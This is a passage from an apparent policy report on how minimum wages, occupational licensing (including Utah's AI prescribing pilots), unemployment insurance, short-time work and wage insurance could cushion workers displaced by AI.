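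The evidence for the wage explanation is strong for the first few years but weak for the decades after. According to the ifo Institute's *Bridging the Divide*, unemployment in eastern Germany had fallen from highs of around 20 percent to 7.1 percent by the end of 2023, while wages were still about 80 percent of the western average. Emigration may explain part of the decline, since 1.8 million mostly young, skilled workers left the east between 1989 and 2006.

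### Germany's minimum wage of 2015

Collective agreements had long served as an unofficial minimum wage in Germany. Their coverage fell from 82 percent of workers in 1996 to about 55 percent in 2015, and pay near the bottom stagnated. In 2015 the government introduced a national minimum of €8.50 an hour, about 57 percent of the median wage, according to *The effect of the minimum wage introduction in Germany* (2021).

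Germany's introduction of a national minimum wage affected 15 percent of employees. Dustmann, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wage*, compared workers and local areas that were more and less exposed to it. They found that it raised pay without reducing employment. Low-paid workers also moved to larger, more productive firms that paid better, and these moves accounted for up to 17 percent of the increase in wages.

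Germany's minimum wage may have hurt the smallest firms. Böckler Impuls' *Mindestlohn steigert die Produktivität* (2020), a research summary, notes that the number of firms with fewer than three employees fell while larger ones grew, especially in the regions where the minimum wage affected the most people. Workers at firms that closed because they could not afford the wage floor seem to have found jobs at firms that could, whereas in a simple competitive model such closures are a loss.

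Reallocation depends on other firms having vacancies. In January 1991, eastern Germany had only 14.5 percent as many vacancies as a year earlier, so most people whose employers could not afford the new wages had nowhere better to go. Dustmann warned in a UCL press release that the German economy was doing well in 2015 and that the results might not apply to other times or places. Still, Findeisen, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Transforming Institutions* that the early growth in eastern wages went together with rapid movement of workers between plants.

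### Minimum wages and automatable jobs

Total employment can stay stable while particular workers lose out. *People Versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) used survey data from 1980 to 2015 to study low-skilled Americans in jobs that employers could easily automate. When the minimum wage rose, low-skilled workers held a smaller share of automatable jobs, and those who had such jobs became more likely to be out of work or in worse jobs later. Older, low-skilled workers in manufacturing were among the hardest hit, while opportunities for higher-skilled workers seemed to improve.

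Both studies could be right. A supermarket might respond to a higher minimum wage by replacing five cashiers with self-service tills and hiring two technicians, while a nearby warehouse hires three younger people. Total employment would not change, but the cashiers might still be out of work. The later German study does not rule out such losses, and it did not take place while machine costs were falling sharply. The American data end before software could write, analyse and hold a conversation, so they cannot show how strongly employers would respond to a wage floor now.

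### Which floors would matter for AI

AI first threatens many office and professional jobs that pay well above the legal minimum. With a floor at 57 percent of the median, as in Germany in 2015, a worker on median pay would have to lose 43 percent of it before the minimum affected her, and a worker on twice the median would have to lose more than 70 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, cognitive workers' pay falls by 43 percent or more only if wages are fully flexible.

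Pay floors set by collective agreements would start to reduce employment much sooner than the legal minimum wage would. Suppose an agreement sets a claims handler's pay at $30 an hour, and software reduces the value of her work to $26 an hour. She might accept $26 to keep her job, but the agreement bars the insurer from offering it. The insurer stops replacing people who leave and may dismiss others, even though everyone there earns well above the legal minimum.

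Opt-out clauses can prevent this by letting individual firms pay less than the agreed wage. Sinn recommends them where management and employees both consent. He also suggests that firms give existing employees shares in return for smaller raises. This idea suits AI automation particularly well, because automation is likely to reduce the value of some work while raising profits. But new employees would receive the lower wage without shares, so young people would bear most of the loss.

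Professional pay scales could be harder to adjust. A government department may pay analysts according to grade and years of service, whatever the market value of their work. Because the department has no profits to lose, it could keep everyone at full pay for years after software had taken over half their tasks. Taxpayers would pay for this, and graduates would have fewer jobs to apply for if the department stopped hiring to stay within its budget.

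The legal minimum matters most when displaced people look for low-paid work. If a town's shops could employ all the new applicants only at $13 an hour, a $15 floor would leave some of them without jobs. This is more likely if displaced office workers can change occupation easily. Pay in those jobs could fall towards the floor if thousands of them can start within a week, but it may rise well above the floor if licences, training or employers' doubts keep them out.

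The same crowding is also the best argument for a floor. Suppose a care worker earns $16 an hour and brings in $20 an hour for the care home. If 50 laid-off clerks apply for her job, the home can cut her pay to $12, even though her work is worth as much as before, because she would struggle to find another position. A floor of $15 prevents most of that cut and still leaves her profitable to employ. It might, however, stop the home from creating extra jobs that would bring in only $13 an hour. A floor therefore does more good and less harm when pay is falling because applicants are plentiful than when it is falling because the work has lost value. Fast automation could cause both kinds of pay decline at once, in different occupations.

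Even without a minimum wage, pay could fall only so far, because few people work for less than they can get in benefits. Sinn puts German social assistance for a family of four at around 45 percent of average western German wage income in the 1990s, and argues that no wage agreement could go much below that level. Many workers are also unwilling to take a pay cut. When Akerlof and colleagues asked eastern Germans whether they would take a job that paid up to 20 percent less than their old one, only 28 percent said yes.

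A government can also leave the floor in place and pay employers part of the wage. If a job is worth $12 an hour to an employer and the minimum is $15, a subsidy of a little over $3 makes it worth filling. Akerlof and colleagues proposed subsidies of this kind for eastern Germany, and estimated that covering even three-quarters of wages would cost very little. Each person who moved from unemployment into work improved the public budget by 79 percent of their previous compensation, because the government paid less in benefits and collected more in taxes and contributions. The savings would be much smaller in the United States, where most unemployed people stop receiving benefits within months.

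## Occupational licences

A laid-off claims clerk can start work in a shop within days. But to become a practical nurse or an electrician, she will usually need an occupational licence, which is government permission to do a particular kind of work. People typically get one by completing a training programme and passing an exam.

About one in five employed Americans aged 16 to 64 holds a licence, according to *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022). *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?* (Johnson and Kleiner, 2018) uses a slightly different measure and finds that about 25 percent of the workforce needs one, up from 5 percent in 1950. Most of the growth came from states licensing more occupations. More than 1,100 occupations now require a licence in at least one state, but only 60 require one in every state.

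Licences make it slower for displaced workers to enter occupations that are still hiring, which is one reason office workers in the model by Korinek and colleagues find it so hard to change occupation. Licences also stop software from doing tasks reserved for licence holders on its own, even if it does them well. That protects licence holders and delays cheaper service for everyone else. A general law that a human must make certain decisions also protects jobs, but a licence limits which humans may do the work.

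### What it costs a clerk to qualify

Licensing requirements differ greatly between occupations. Kleiner and Soltas note that an adult can qualify to drive a tractor-trailer by passing a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, while an electrician needs several years of classes and apprenticeship.

Suppose the clerk used to earn $52,000 a year and could now earn $34,000 in a shop. With round numbers for illustration, her options might look like this:

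| | Truck driver | Practical nurse | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to qualify | 2 months | 15 months | 4 years |
| Fees | $5,000 | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| Pay during training | None | None | $161,000 in total |
| Shop pay she gives up | $5,700 | $42,500 | $136,000 |
| Net cost of qualifying | $10,700 | $57,500 | None (she gains $21,000) |
| Yearly pay afterwards | $55,000 | $60,000 | $62,000 |
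| Time to earn back the cost | 6 months | 2.2 years | None |

All three options pay off if she has enough working years left. Nursing requires her to go 15 months without wages, and in most American states unemployment benefits end after six months. The apprenticeship costs her nothing overall, but she has to find an employer to take her on and then earn less than she did as a clerk for four years. If she lost her job in early 2028, she would qualify in 2032, two years after the end of the period that Korinek and colleagues model.

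Training places can also run out. If 2,000 displaced clerks apply to a college that admits 200 nursing students a year, the last of them will start nine years after the first. That wait might be tolerable if clerical jobs decline over fifteen years, but not if they decline over three.

Abolishing the licence would save only the cost of training that employers and customers would not require without it. A hospital, for example, would still want nurses who know how to give medicines.

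### Whether the training is worth it

Kleiner and Soltas tried to measure this by comparing states with different licensing rules, such as Minnesota, which licenses dental assistants, and Wisconsin, which doesn't. Using national survey data collected since 2015, they compared each occupation's pay and employment in states where many of its workers held licences with those in states where few did, after adjusting for general differences between states and between occupations. Their method assumes that states differ in which occupations they license for largely arbitrary reasons.

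They estimate that licensing an occupation raises its hourly pay by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, but reduces the number of people in it by 29 percent. Take a state with 1,000 opticians who earn $20 an hour and work 40 hours a week. With a licence requirement, it would have about 710 opticians, earning $23 an hour and working about 41 hours. The opticians' combined pay would be 16 percent lower.

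Kleiner and Soltas infer from these changes who gains and who loses. If the higher pay made up for the extra training, at least as many people as before would choose the occupation, so the fall in employment suggests that workers lose. Customers lose if their total spending on the occupation falls, because that implies that the better service was not worth the higher price to them. This second inference requires that customers can switch fairly easily to other services. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that higher pay covers 60 percent of what the required training costs workers, and that better service makes up for 80 percent of the price increase.

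Overall, licensing eliminates about 12 percent of an occupation's surplus, which is the total benefit workers and customers get from trading with each other. If that benefit were $100 million a year, workers would lose about $8.4 million and customers about $3.6 million.

These averages combine people already in an occupation with people trying to enter it, and the two groups' interests conflict. When a state introduces a licence, it often exempts existing workers, who then get the higher pay without the training. Newcomers, including workers displaced from other occupations, have to complete the training. The model also leaves out the difficulty of changing occupation or moving to another state. Kleiner and Soltas say that including it would strengthen their case against these licences, and it would matter most when many people had to change occupation at once.

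### The case for licences

Customers often cannot tell good work from bad until it is too late. A homeowner may not find out that an electrician has wired her house badly until it catches fire. If she cannot tell which electricians have proper training, she will not pay extra for it, and fewer of them will get it. A licence solves this problem by requiring everyone in the trade to be trained. It can also protect people who never chose the worker, such as pedestrians passing a building site.

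The results for opticians and dental assistants are therefore weak evidence about doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing benefits customers more in occupations that more states license. Extending that trend beyond their data suggests that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by 50 percent in occupations that every state licenses, and not at all in those that no state licenses. If so, licensing the first group is worth its cost.

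Studies differ on whether licensing rules improve health. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees found that American state and city laws passed in the early twentieth century, which required midwives to have a licence and so a minimum level of training, reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. Kleiner and three co-authors found that stricter limits on what nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) may do without a doctor raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent, with no detectable effect on infant deaths.

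### New York's taxi medallions

Anyone who meets the requirements can get an ordinary licence. New York also limited the number of permits for its yellow cabs. For decades, only a cab with a medallion, a metal plate on the bonnet, could pick up passengers who hailed it in the street. A 1937 law stopped the city from issuing more medallions, and by the late 2010s there were about 13,600, roughly as many as when the law passed.

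Owners could sell their medallions or lease them to other drivers, so people bought them as investments. The price of such a permit depends on the income it brings in (after the costs of running the cab), the return r that buyers want and the yearly growth g they expect:

price = income ÷ (r − g)

Suppose a taxi medallion earns its owner $40,000 a year and buyers want a return of 8 percent. If they expect the income to stay the same, they will pay $500,000. If they expect it to grow by 4 percent a year, they will pay $1 million. If competition then cuts the income to $24,000 and buyers expect it to shrink by 4 percent a year, they will pay only $200,000. The income has fallen by 40 percent and the price by 80 percent. An owner who borrowed $700,000 at 5 percent owes $35,000 a year in interest alone, more than the medallion now brings in.

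The price of a taxi medallion rose from about $200,000 in the early 2000s to more than $1 million in 2014. Many buyers were drivers who regarded their medallion as a pension. They borrowed most of the price, often with interest-only loans, and some borrowed more as the medallion's value rose.

Uber began operating in the city in 2011. Passengers booked its cars through an app instead of hailing them in the street. City rules treated this much like phoning a car service, and the city did not limit the number of cars that could take bookings. By 2018 about 80,000 cars were working for ride-hailing apps, or six for every yellow cab. Passengers gained, especially outside Manhattan, where yellow cabs had rarely gone.

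The price of a medallion fell below $200,000, and hundreds of owners went bankrupt. The city stopped issuing most new permits for ride-hailing cars in 2018, seven years after Uber arrived. In 2021, after drivers went on hunger strike, it agreed to guarantee reduced loans of up to $170,000 per medallion. *The New York Times* argued in a 2019 investigation that reckless lending was largely to blame, since medallion prices had risen far faster than drivers' incomes. With less debt, owners would still have lost income to Uber, but fewer would have been ruined.

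Nobody can sell a nursing or law licence, but many people borrow heavily to qualify for one. A pharmacist with $150,000 in student loans is counting on years of good pay to repay them. If a state let software do much of her work, her pay might fall while she still owed the same amount. Licence holders therefore have a strong financial reason to resist such changes, whether or not the changes are safe.

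Keeping the law as it is may not protect them either. Medallion taxis kept their legal monopoly on street hails, but passengers found another way to get a ride. A state can reserve legal advice for lawyers, but it can hardly stop people from asking a chatbot about their lease.

### Accepting licences from other states

States could make licences more flexible by accepting each other's. In an example from Johnson and Kleiner's study, a teacher with ten years' experience in New Hampshire cannot teach in an Illinois public school without substantial new coursework. They examined 22 occupations that every state licenses and found that people in them were 28 percent less likely than others to move between states. Much of the gap had causes other than licences, such as the local customers that barbers and lawyers would lose if they moved.

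To remove such differences, Johnson and Kleiner looked only at people who had moved at least 50 miles and were living outside the state where they were born. The gap shrank to 5 percent, so if 300 out of 10,000 unlicensed workers moved to another state in a given year, about 285 out of 10,000 licensed ones would. The gap was 7 percent for occupations in which at least one exam varies from state to state and 2 percent for those with only national exams. Johnson and Kleiner had no data on changes in the rules, so they could not prove that licences caused the gap. They estimate that the spread of licensing explains only about 1 percent of the decline in interstate moves since 1980, and they also call its contribution small in the version they published in 2020.

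The evidence on recognising other states' licences is mixed. In an earlier draft of their paper, Johnson and Kleiner found that more lawyers moved when states agreed to accept each other's licences. But DePasquale and Stange found that an agreement letting nurses work across state lines changed neither the number of nurses working nor how often they moved. Since 2019, when Arizona began to recognise most licences from other states, more than twenty states have passed similar laws. These laws spare experienced people pointless paperwork, but they don't help a clerk who has never had a licence.

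States can relax their licensing rules quickly when they want to, as they did during the pandemic. In spring 2020, governors used emergency powers, often within days, to let doctors and nurses from other states treat patients in person or by video. Some states let retired clinicians return to work or let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision, and New Jersey offered temporary licences to some doctors who had trained abroad. Many of these waivers expired with the emergency, and patients who had been seeing an out-of-state doctor by video had to find another.

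Those waivers worked quickly because they applied to people who already had the skills. Most displaced office workers don't, so a governor could not make them competent nurses by waiving the licence requirement. It is also unclear whether mass layoffs would count as an emergency under laws written with epidemics and floods in mind.

### Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah has been testing whether AI can safely do work that the law reserves for doctors. The state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The office can extend it twice, by up to a year each time, or end it at any point. Only the legislature, or the agency through its normal procedures, can change the rule for everyone.

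The first prescribing trial began in January 2026. A chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances such as opioids. Each renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks for an existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about medical history. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

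The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of doctors' review of prescription renewals. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the system issues them. In the third, doctors check only a random sample, which Dinsmore puts at about 10 percent.

The state has published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. Out of 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

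| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal but the doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| AI passed the case on and the doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| AI passed the case on and the doctor thought this was overcautious | 87 |

Without a doctor's check, the system would have renewed a prescription that the doctor was not yet ready to approve in 65 of every 1,000 requests. The doctor often just wanted a recent lab result, so this figure is not a count of patients who would have been harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial, states that Doctronic had rated the disagreements so far as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the office did not yet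 have strong evidence of benefits.

The office also made the trial stricter. Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total, or fewer than two per drug on average. Now each group of drugs needs 250 renewals. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including one that treats irregular heartbeats.

### The acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah let an AI issue new prescriptions. Adults can use an app from Nolla Health to get creams and other topical treatments for mild acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to medical questions, and can prescribe only treatments approved in advance.

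ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the oversight loosens:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

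The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases, but it is too early to judge the pilot itself.

A staged review catches common mistakes better than rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 500, the chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 100 patients would be 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82 percent. Among 500 patients it would still be 37 percent. That risk may be acceptable for a mild acne cream, because few mistakes would do lasting damage. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, so there is a stronger reason to keep doctors involved for longer.

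### Objections from doctors, lawyers and pharmacists

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and make sure the medicine still works. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal and noting that the board has only an advisory role. The board has since set up a working group that meets the AI office regularly and comments on new proposals.

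In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, the board's chair, says that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. For example, someone on a blood thinner may have developed an ulcer, which makes the drug dangerous. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' fears for their income. Doctors and companies like Doctronic both have financial interests at stake, but that doesn't settle whether the system would notice the ulcer. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, is open to AI prescribing but thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, just as it would demand years of training and tests from a doctor.

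Another dispute concerns federal law, which Utah cannot waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device, in which case it might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. An agency spokesperson told Perrone that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots, but the agency has signalled that it will take a hands-off approach. If a later administration took a stricter view, the trials could end even if they had gone well.

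Responsibility for mistakes is also unclear. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract vague about what would happen if an error injured a patient. The state's AI office says that patients can still sue and that companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover. Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed doctor.

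That last requirement keeps doctors legally necessary, but not as many of them. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, expects AI to let each doctor look after thousands more patients. In a state with too few doctors, that could mostly mean more people get care. If demand for care did not grow, a few doctors would supervise the software and others would have less to do, even though the licence law had barely changed.

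A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) argued that pharmacists should have at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as the AI, because they know what other medicines a patient is taking and, unlike a chatbot, can measure her blood pressure. His argument also applies to people with less training. If software can safely handle part of a doctor's or nurse's work, someone who uses it might need less than 15 months of training to do the rest. Utah's agreements open reserved work to companies rather than to displaced clerks, but a state could test shorter training in the same way. A nurse could check every case at first and fewer as the results came in.

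## Unemployment insurance and other support for lost earnings

In most American states, a laid-off clerk who goes 15 months without wages while training as a practical nurse could draw unemployment insurance for only the first six months, and only if the state approved the course as a substitute for looking for work. The system suits someone like a builder who loses his job in a recession and finds a similar one within months. AI could leave many people at once with no similar job to find.

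### Where the money comes from

Each state runs its own unemployment fund under federal rules. Employers pay a tax into it for every employee, at a higher rate if they have laid off many people. The tax applies to each worker's annual pay only up to a cap, which federal law requires to be at least $7,000. The cap is $7,000 in California and Florida and more than $70,000 in Washington State. Employers also pay a federal tax, normally $42 a year per worker, which covers administration and loans to states whose funds run out of money.

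Congress last raised the minimum taxable wage base for unemployment insurance in 1983, to $7,000 per worker. That was nearly half of average annual pay then and is about a tenth now. A state that uses the minimum and charges 3 percent collects $210 a year per worker, whether the worker earns $30,000 or $300,000. If AI put a fifth of workers out of a job and doubled the pay of everyone else, total pay would rise by 60 percent. The fund would still lose a fifth of its income, just as claims rose sharply.

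Employers whose layoffs lead to claims may pay only a small part of the cost. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that caps often limit how far an employer's contributions can rise after layoffs. California's top rate is 6.2 percent, or $434 per worker a year. Suppose the insurer with ten clerks dismisses five of them, who each earned $52,000. They could claim up to $11,700 each, or $58,500 together. The insurer would owe at most $2,170 a year for the five who remain, so it would need 27 years to cover the cost.

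The recession that began in late 2007 drained many of these funds. About three dozen states had to borrow from the federal government, and their debt peaked at more than $40 billion in 2011. When a state is slow to repay, its employers' federal tax rises by $21 per worker each year until the debt is gone. Many states also cut benefits. Until 2011 every state offered up to 26 weeks of benefits, but about a dozen now offer less. California borrowed again in the pandemic and still owed about $20 billion in 2025.

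### What a displaced analyst would get

Benefits usually replace about half of a worker's former pay, up to a cap that varies widely between states. An analyst who earned $80,000 a year, or about $1,540 a week, would have received these amounts under the rules of 2025:

| | Washington | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly benefit | $770 | $450 | $275 |
| Share of her former pay | 50% | 29% | 18% |
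| Maximum number of weeks | 26 | 26 | 12 |
| Total if she finds no work | $20,020 | $11,700 | $3,300 |

She may also lose her health insurance. Edwards (2026) calls this the main obstacle to any long-term programme for the unemployed, ahead of labour market issues or government competence. A laid-off worker can usually keep her employer's plan for a while, but she must pay the employer's share as well as her own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, or roughly $2,300 a month with the permitted administrative fee. The analyst's benefit in California is $1,950 a month, so it would not cover the premium, let alone her rent. She could buy a private plan or apply for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, but Congress made deep cuts to Medicaid in 2025.

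Many households have too little in savings to get through a loss of earnings. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 37 percent of people could not have paid for a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent, according to *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, published by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth. Equitable Growth says unemployment insurance was never meant to support the country through a structural change in the labour market, but it considers the programme well worth improving.

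Even a generous unemployment benefit covers only the months without work, not lower pay in the next job. If the analyst takes a job at $55,000 after half a year, she has lost $40,000 in pay while unemployed and will lose another $25,000 each year after that. After two years in the new job, most of her loss has come from lower pay.

### People outside the system

A freelance translator whose clients switch to translation software usually gets no unemployment benefit, because nobody has paid unemployment insurance tax on her behalf. The United States had an estimated 16.5 million self-employed people in 2025, according to Equitable Growth, and official data may miss some independent contractors. Part-time workers may have earned too little to qualify.

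New graduates don't qualify either, because most states require about a year of earnings. About 1.2 million Americans left high school for the labour market in 2024, and another 1.2 million finished a bachelor's degree. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer newcomers, an unemployment fund could look healthy while many young people struggle to find their first jobs.

Other people lose their claim because they stop looking for work. In the harshest scenario Dynan and colleagues consider, the unemployment rate rises by 2 percentage points, but the share of adults working or looking for work falls by 4 points. Most people without jobs in that scenario would not count as unemployed, and would have no claim under rules that require them to look for work.

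### Extra weeks that stop too soon

A permanent programme extends unemployment benefits by 13 or 20 weeks in states where unemployment passes certain thresholds. Under one version, a state's unemployment rate must be at least 6.5 percent and at least 110 percent of its level in the same season of either of the previous two years.

Suppose AI pushes a state's unemployment rate from 4 to 8 percent and keeps it there. The extra weeks of benefits are available for the first two years. They stop in the third because the rate is no higher than in either of the previous two years, even though jobs are just as scarce. Congress faced this problem after the financial crisis and temporarily let states compare the rate with three earlier years instead of two. The comparison makes sense for recessions, which end, but it is brittle if the jobs never come back.

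Florida's limit on weeks of unemployment benefits adjusts late because the state sets it each year using the previous summer's unemployment rate. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, Floridians could still receive only 12 weeks because unemployment had been low in summer 2019. The limit didn't rise to 19 weeks until January 2021. More than 20 percent of the state's claimants used up their benefits during 2020, compared with 6 percent nationally.

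### What happened in 2020

In the last week of March 2020, around 6 million people filed new unemployment claims, up from just over 200,000 a week at the start of the month. Only two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, Congress had created a temporary benefit for self-employed and gig workers and given other unemployed workers extra weekly payments and more weeks of benefits.

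Lawmakers wanted to replace each person's lost pay in full. But many states ran their systems on decades-old software that could not calculate a separate top-up for each claimant, so Congress gave everyone the same $600 a week. It chose that amount because, together with the ordinary benefit, it roughly matched the average claimant's pay.

A Californian who had earned $500 a week received $850, or 170 percent of her pay. The analyst received $1,050, or 68 percent of hers. Ganong, Noel and Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more than they had earned. The payments were expensive, but they reached people while they needed them.

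The temporary benefit for the self-employed shows that gaps in coverage can be closed. Equitable Growth reports that the expansion raised the share of unemployed people receiving benefits from less than a third in ordinary years to as much as 88 percent, though the share was 90 percent in California and only 25 percent in Florida. The rushed expansion also attracted fraud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits totaled between $100 billion and $135 billion.

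The $600 supplement ended on 31 July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10 percent, because Congress had tied it to a date instead of an unemployment rate. Supporters of automatic triggers want to avoid such sudden cutoffs. The pandemic was also an unusually easy case for quick legislation, since everybody could see the cause of the job losses and most people thought it was temporary. Job losses from AI might build up over two years while politicians argued about the cause.

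### Paying employers to keep people on

Germany relied heavily on short-time work in 2009. Under this scheme, a firm cuts its workers' hours instead of dismissing them, and the state replaces 60 percent of the take-home pay they lose, or 67 percent for parents. If a worker without children takes home €2,000 a month and her hours are halved, she gets €1,000 from her employer and €600 from the state.

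About 1.5 million Germans were on short-time work at the peak, in spring 2009. Although output fell by more than 5 percent that year, AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) describes Germany as the only member of the G7 group of rich countries to avoid rising unemployment. Short-time work helped, but Burda and Hunt later pointed out that German firms had also hired cautiously in the preceding boom, so they had fewer people to dismiss, and that many could let staff take time off for overtime they had already worked.

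The policy worked because the orders returned. An exporter of machine tools needed its machinists again in 2010 and avoided the cost of finding and training new ones. But if software has taken over half the work in a claims office, putting ten clerks on half-time only postpones the dismissal of five. Those five will be older when they start looking for work, and other displaced clerks may have taken the vacancies. Giupponi and Landais found a similar pattern in Italy, where a comparable scheme kept people in their jobs while it lasted but did little for them afterwards, and held back hiring at more productive firms nearby.

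Delay has some value in itself, because it gives people time to retire. In the occupation of 100,000 that has to shrink by 30 percent, stretching a three-year decline to five years would reduce layoffs from 21,000 to 15,000. Employers would have to keep surplus workers for a total of 30,000 working years:

4,000 + 8,000 + 12,000 + 6,000 = 30,000

If each of them earned $50,000 and the state paid 60 percent of that, the cost would be $900 million, or $150,000 for every layoff avoided. That is ten times the $15,000 assumed for an unemployment claim. Short-time work is a very expensive way to slow a permanent change, but it could still be worthwhile for a few months, especially if people spent the free hours training.

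### Insuring wages instead of jobs

Wage insurance pays people whose new job pays less than their old one. The United States ran such a scheme for workers aged 50 and over as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. It paid half the difference between old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year.

Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) gives the example of a 52-year-old assembly-line worker in rural Tennessee who loses her job to foreign competition. If she earned $45,000 and took a new job at $33,000, wage insurance would pay her $6,000 in the first year and, because payments are capped, $4,000 in the second. Her income in the first year would then be $39,000. Unlike unemployment benefits, which stop when she starts work, the subsidy is paid only if she takes a job.

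*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, compares people who were just old enough to qualify for the scheme when they lost their jobs with people who were slightly too young. A few months' difference in age should matter little to an employer, so any jump in employment at the cut-off probably came from the insurance. AI Frontiers reports that the scheme raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits. Those who qualified also earned more over the following years, mainly because they spent less time out of work.

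This is some of the best evidence for any policy in this field, but it comes from a small programme for older workers hurt by trade. People who returned to work sooner may have taken some jobs from other applicants, which hardly matters with a few thousand people insured but could matter a great deal with millions. The savings might also shrink, because getting someone back to work early saved more under Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered unusually long benefits, than it would under ordinary unemployment insurance.

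The old limits would also exclude many office workers. The analyst who takes a job at $55,000 would get nothing. If she took one at $48,000, she would lose $64,000 in earnings over two years and receive $10,000.

### Proposals made in 2026

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the Brookings Institution economist Robert Litan, estimates the cost of a new programme for displaced workers. Litan also helped write Brookings' 2005 plan, *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, which would have covered half of a displaced full-time worker's lost pay, up to $10,000 a year for two years. It would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per American worker.

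Wage insurance on those terms would be cheap even in a much larger disruption. If AI pushed 3 million people into worse-paid jobs and all of them received the $10,000 maximum, it would cost $30 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of GDP. The cost is low partly because people who cannot find work receive nothing.

*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, focuses on unemployment benefits. The institute wants higher and longer benefits, common rules on who qualifies, and a tax that does not reward employers for keeping their former staff off benefits. It has doubts about a separate programme for people displaced by AI, because officials would have to decide who had lost a job to AI, and Congress might let the programme lapse, as it did with Trade Adjustment Assistance.

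Equitable Growth would set federal minimum standards for benefits and funding, and expand the programme automatically when unemployment rises rapidly. It also supports a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but do not qualify for unemployment insurance, such as the translator and the new graduate. In an earlier paper on the lessons of trade assistance, Equitable Growth (2026) recommended that aid match the scale of the disruption and not require a complicated approval process. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which Equitable Growth published in November, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify waiting.

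The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, overlaps heavily with these ideas. It combines a national minimum benefit, automatic triggers tied to layoffs, and federal wage insurance for older workers. So the main disagreement is now over what the triggers should measure rather than whether to have them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats high unemployment as the strongest single signal and reserves its bigger measures for worse cases. At 5 percent unemployment, it recommends measures including wage insurance, training grants and licensing reform. A formal trigger at that level would not be reached in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, in which unemployment rises to only 4.6 percent even though AI performs 12 percent of all tasks. Anthropic accepts that governments would also need to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and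 labour's share of income.

All the broader plans would be hard to fund unless Congress also changed the tax. In the extreme scenario, 11.9 percent of American workers, or about 20 million people, are unemployed. Paying each of them $25,000 a year would cost $500 billion. That is just over 1 percent of GDP in that scenario, a smaller share than the country spent in 2020. But employers would owe about $3,300 for each of the 150 million remaining workers. Raising that much would take a tax of 48 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or a little under 5 percent on all pay if pay averaged $70,000.

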